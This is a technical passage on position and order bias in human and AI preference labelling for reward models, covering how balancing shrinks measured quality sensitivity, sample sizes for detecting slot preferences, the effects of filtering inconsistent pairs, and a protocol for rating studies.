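The simple model also assumes that b is constant. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) drops that assumption for chess, where the advantage of moving first may be larger between strong players. Position effects in rating may vary too. Among the AI judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, position bias was strongest for verdicts on relevance and weakest for those on naturalness. A developer who asks raters several questions about each pair should therefore estimate a separate b for each question, if there are enough labels.

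### Why balancing shrinks the response to quality

In the balanced example, A won 59.5% of the time instead of 60%. This small loss is systematic. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it becomes large when judges strongly prefer one slot.

Let f be the chance that a judge picks the first of two equally good responses. The net first-slot preference, D, is then 2f − 1. Now make one response very slightly better, by a small gap d:

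1. In the logistic curve behind the Bradley–Terry model, a small gap changes a probability by d times the probability times its complement. The better response's chance of winning therefore rises by d × f(1 − f), whichever slot it is in.
2. Averaged over the two orders, its chance of winning starts at 50% and rises by that same amount.
3. An analyst who ignores position reads this as a rise from an ordinary 50% chance. At 50%, a gap of d should raise the probability by d/4, so the analyst estimates a gap of 4f(1 − f) × d.
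4. Since f = (1 + D)/2, the factor 4f(1 − f) equals (1 + D)(1 − D), or 1 − D².

Balancing removes the tilt towards one response but leaves only this fraction of the measured response to quality.

| Picks the first of two equal responses | D | Response to quality that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 99.96% |
| 61% | 0.22 | 95% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 36% |

With a 90% preference for the first response, position decides most verdicts and quality has little effect. A response that would win 60% of the time on quality alone wins 93% of the time when it comes first and 14% when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it wins just under 54% of the time.

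The 36% factor is exact only for nearly equal responses. With the same 90% preference, a quality gap of 4 would keep 64% of its size. Balanced data therefore shrink small gaps proportionally more than large ones. Cai and colleagues point out that a single set of Bradley–Terry scores generally can't fit such averages exactly.

Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on AI judges. They estimated each judge's slot preference on one set of questions, then measured its sensitivity to quality on other questions, with and without a position term. Including the term raised the measured sensitivity of 14 of the 15 judges, from 0.36 to 0.67 in the case of Llama-4-Scout. The observed shrinkage closely matched 1 − D² across the judges, with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale.

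Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results still left Llama-4-Scout with only 54% of its position-adjusted sensitivity, although the median judge kept 93%. The study had no human judges, but the algebra applies to any judge, including a person, whose choices fit the study's statistical model.

If every rater has the same slot preference, the shrinkage mostly makes good and bad systems look closer in quality than they are. The shrinkage does more damage when a developer compares raters, because a rater with a strong slot preference can look insensitive to quality, and the developer may drop her or give her labels less weight. On one dataset, Mixtral-8x7B was the second least sensitive of 20 AI judges before the adjustment for position and ranked 15th afterwards. On another, adding the position term moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 at the top of the ranking, which matched the order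 from 1,689 human votes.

Unbalanced orders do worse than balanced ones. A calculation in the same paper assumes that a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 73% of the time, and that the better response comes first in only 40% of comparisons. A fit without a position term then recovers 53% of the judge's true sensitivity, compared with about 79% for balanced orders under the 1 − D² rule.

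### How many comparisons reveal a slot preference?

If the sides are random, a developer can test for a slot preference by counting how often raters choose the first slot. For a true share p, the number of independent comparisons needed is about:

n = 1.4² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.4 is half the sum of 1.96 (for a two-sided test at the 5% level) and 0.84 (for 80% power). A test with 80% power detects a preference of the given size four times in five.

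| True share for the first slot | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | About 19,600 |
| 52.5% | About 3,100 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 61% | About 160 |

Halving the preference quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. A study with 500 comparisons could easily miss a 55% share for one slot, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that raters don't favour a slot.

Clear differences in quality also make the preference for the first response harder to detect. Suppose the raters who pick the first of two equal responses 61% of the time see pairs in which the better response would win 90% of the time without an order effect. They would choose the first response only 54% of the time, and the developer would need about 1,200 comparisons to detect the preference. The D in the shrinkage formula refers to pairs of equal quality, so the overall share of first-response choices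 understates D.

The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If each rater makes 50 comparisons and any two of her slot choices have a correlation of 0.02, the study needs about twice as many comparisons. Responses to the same prompt cause a similar problem. In simulations by Liu, Liu and colleagues, 95% intervals contained the true value only 83% to 84% of the time when they treated all judgements as independent, and 94% to 95% of the time when they allowed for shared prompts.

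### Why each label needs its displayed order

Preference datasets often store two responses as "chosen" and "rejected", without recording where each one appeared on the rater's screen. Researchers need that information to estimate the effect of position, count how often raters chose the first response, and check that the randomisation worked. They cannot reliably infer it from the order in the final file, because someone may have shuffled the responses after labelling.

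The displayed order also affects how strong a vote is as evidence. Suppose the raters with a 61% preference for the first slot compare A and B, and the developer wants to know which of the two deserves to win 60% of the time. When A is shown first, a vote for A is 1.37 times as likely if A is the better response than if B is. A vote for B in that order is stronger evidence because it goes against the rater's slot preference, and it is 1.64 times as likely if B is the better response than if A is. If the developer doesn't know the order, every vote has to be given the same weight.

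Recording the order also reduces the number of labels needed. With a 90% slot preference, a developer who randomises the order separately for each label but ignores it in the analysis needs about 7.7 times as many labels to measure a small quality gap as precisely as with unbiased raters (1/0.36²). Fitting a position term reduces this to about 2.8 times (1/0.36), because the term explains much of the variation in the choices. With a 61% preference, the multiples are only 1.10 and 1.05.

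Ghafouri and colleagues include order consistency among their checks for whether a label reflects a real preference. They accept that checking every label would be expensive, and suggest using small subsets of repeated items instead.

### Single labels and discarded pairs

Randomising the order can make averages fair, but individual labels can still depend on the order the rater saw. In the worked example, A's chance of winning changes by 21 percentage points depending on its slot. If a rater judges the pair only once, nobody can determine later whether she would have chosen differently in the other order. This matters when a single label decides something, such as whether a response counts as harmful.

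A tempting solution is to judge every pair in both orders and keep only the pairs with consistent verdicts. This cancels position in an unexpected way. If the two choices are independent, the odds that a surviving verdict favours A are the product of the odds in the two orders:

(1.5 × 1.56) × (1.5 ÷ 1.56) = 2.25

Filtering removes the position factor but counts quality twice. A response that would win 60% of the time without a position effect wins 69% of the remaining pairs, so the filtered data overstate how strongly raters prefer it.

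The filter also removes close cases more often than clear ones. With the same raters, it would keep 48% of evenly matched pairs and 81% of pairs in which one response should win 90% of the time. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would have fewer examples of the distinctions that raters find hard.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only clear preferences for its preference model, because people often changed their minds about slight ones. This kept 291 of the 673 pairs in which people stated a preference, so the model's 72.8% accuracy applies only to clear preferences.

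Discarding inconsistent raters can also change the labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed people who gave conflicting scores to similar prompts, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. These raters tended to give lower harm ratings, so removing them made the dataset stricter. The researchers leave open whether this produces a better reward model.

Pairs that get inconsistent verdicts aren't always the most similar ones. Zarei and colleagues' AI judges flipped their verdicts on summaries with an average similarity of 0.876 and were consistent on summaries that averaged 0.868, on a scale where identical texts score 1. But nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases, so the study couldn't show what happens over a wider range of similarity.

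Allowing ties may be better than discarding pairs. In the same study, order disagreements fell by 44% to 65% when the judges could answer "Equal" and had to assess each criterion before deciding. Human raters may respond differently, but a tie keeps a close pair in the dataset and records that it was close.

### How order effects enter reward models

A standard reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't learn to favour a slot, but it can learn to favour the kind of response that usually appeared there. If a newer system's responses always came second and raters favoured the second slot, the reward model would overrate that system's style. Randomising the order removes the link between system and slot, which turns the raters' slot preference into noise.

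Some reward models read two responses together, and these models can also favour a response because of its position. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one such model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 on an instruction-following test with the responses in one order and 29.6 with every pair reversed. The researchers' own model, Rubric-ARM, stayed stable. The researchers also randomised the order when they used Rubric-ARM to train another system.

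A model's preference for one position can change during training. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a reward model for writing at first favoured the second response, and reinforcement learning moved its choices towards an even split. The split still varied between training batches until the researchers added a correction for position.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found position effects even in reward models that score single responses. They listed several possible answers in a question and changed only the position of the correct one. On grade-school maths, the accuracy of one leading model, Skywork-Llama-8B, differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last, but on another set of tasks it didn't differ. They reduced the effect in some models by removing the part of their internal activity that tracked position.

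These studies show that reward models can be sensitive to order, but they don't trace the sensitivity back to human labels. It could also come from the language models that developers use to build reward models.

### Could training reward a favourable order of facts?

Swapping two responses leaves the order of the facts inside each one unchanged. Suppose a system writes two versions of an answer about a medicine that works well but can cause bleeding, one with the risk first and the other with the benefit first. If raters update their opinion as they read, the belief-adjustment model predicts that they will view the medicine more favourably when the benefit comes last. If their first impression dominates, they would view it more favourably when the benefit comes first.

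Suppose raters prefer the version of an answer that ends with the benefit 55% of the time. Counterbalancing shows each version first equally often but doesn't change the order within either version, so the 55% preference remains. A reward model fitted to these labels would score that version about 0.2 higher, and training would then make the system more likely to write that way. This could happen without the developer intending it, even if every fact in the answer were true.

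A preference for one order can be reasonable. A warning at the start helps a reader who stops early, and a clear explanation has to introduce ideas before using them. Order is worrying when it leads readers of the same facts to different beliefs about the medicine.

There seems to be no published experiment that reorders the facts in AI responses, collects human preferences and follows the effect through training. The closest evidence covers separate parts of the argument. Asch's work on lists of traits and Wang and colleagues' work on product summaries show only that order can change people's judgements.

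*On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) adapted Asch's experiment for AI models, using 200 pairs of job candidates described with the same adjectives in different orders. When ChatGPT was shown both candidates together, it preferred the one whose good traits came first. When it rated them separately, it usually gave them equal scores, but when the scores differed, it favoured the one whose bad traits came first. Order within a text can therefore affect an AI model's judgements, but the direction may depend on whether the model judges the candidates together or separately.

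In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models trained on only the early part of each response can score about as well as models trained on whole responses. With one dataset, a model trained on whole responses scored 75.9% on a standard test, compared with 76.4% for a model trained on the first 40% of each response and 69.9% for one trained on the first quarter. With a dataset of responses written by people, the scores were 70.1% for whole responses and 69.9% for the first 40%.

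This doesn't show that early facts count for more. A response that starts well probably continues well, so its opening may simply predict the quality of the rest. There were also some drops in accuracy that can't be seen in the overall scores. In the first dataset, when the researchers kept only 40% of each response, accuracy fell from 81% to 70% on ordinary chat but rose on reasoning.

A direct test would use pairs of responses that contain the same facts in different orders, and separate readers would check that the meaning hasn't changed. Some raters would say which version they prefer, while others would read only one and say what they believe about the subject. Researchers could then check whether a reward model trained on ordinary labels scores the versions differently, and whether further training makes the favoured order more common. Detecting a 55% preference for one version would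 take about 780 independent comparisons.

### A short protocol for a rating study

1. Choose the smallest slot preference that would matter, and calculate the number of comparisons from it. Allow for several labels from the same rater or prompt.
2. Give each rater a separate random order of items, and show each pair in its two orders to equal numbers of raters.
3. If raters will see an AI verdict, record their own judgement first. If they will read debates, use a simultaneous format so that the arguments can change places.
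4. Store the slot of each response as the rater saw it, the item's place in the session, the items before it, the time, and any help on the screen.
5. Repeat a small random share of pairs after a delay, half in the original order and half swapped.
6. Allow ties, and keep inconsistent pairs in the dataset with a note of the inconsistency.
7. Fit the scores with and without a position term, and report the first-slot share for all pairs and for close pairs.
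8. Where a single label has serious consequences, collect several judgements in each order.
9. Test the order of facts inside responses in a separate experiment.
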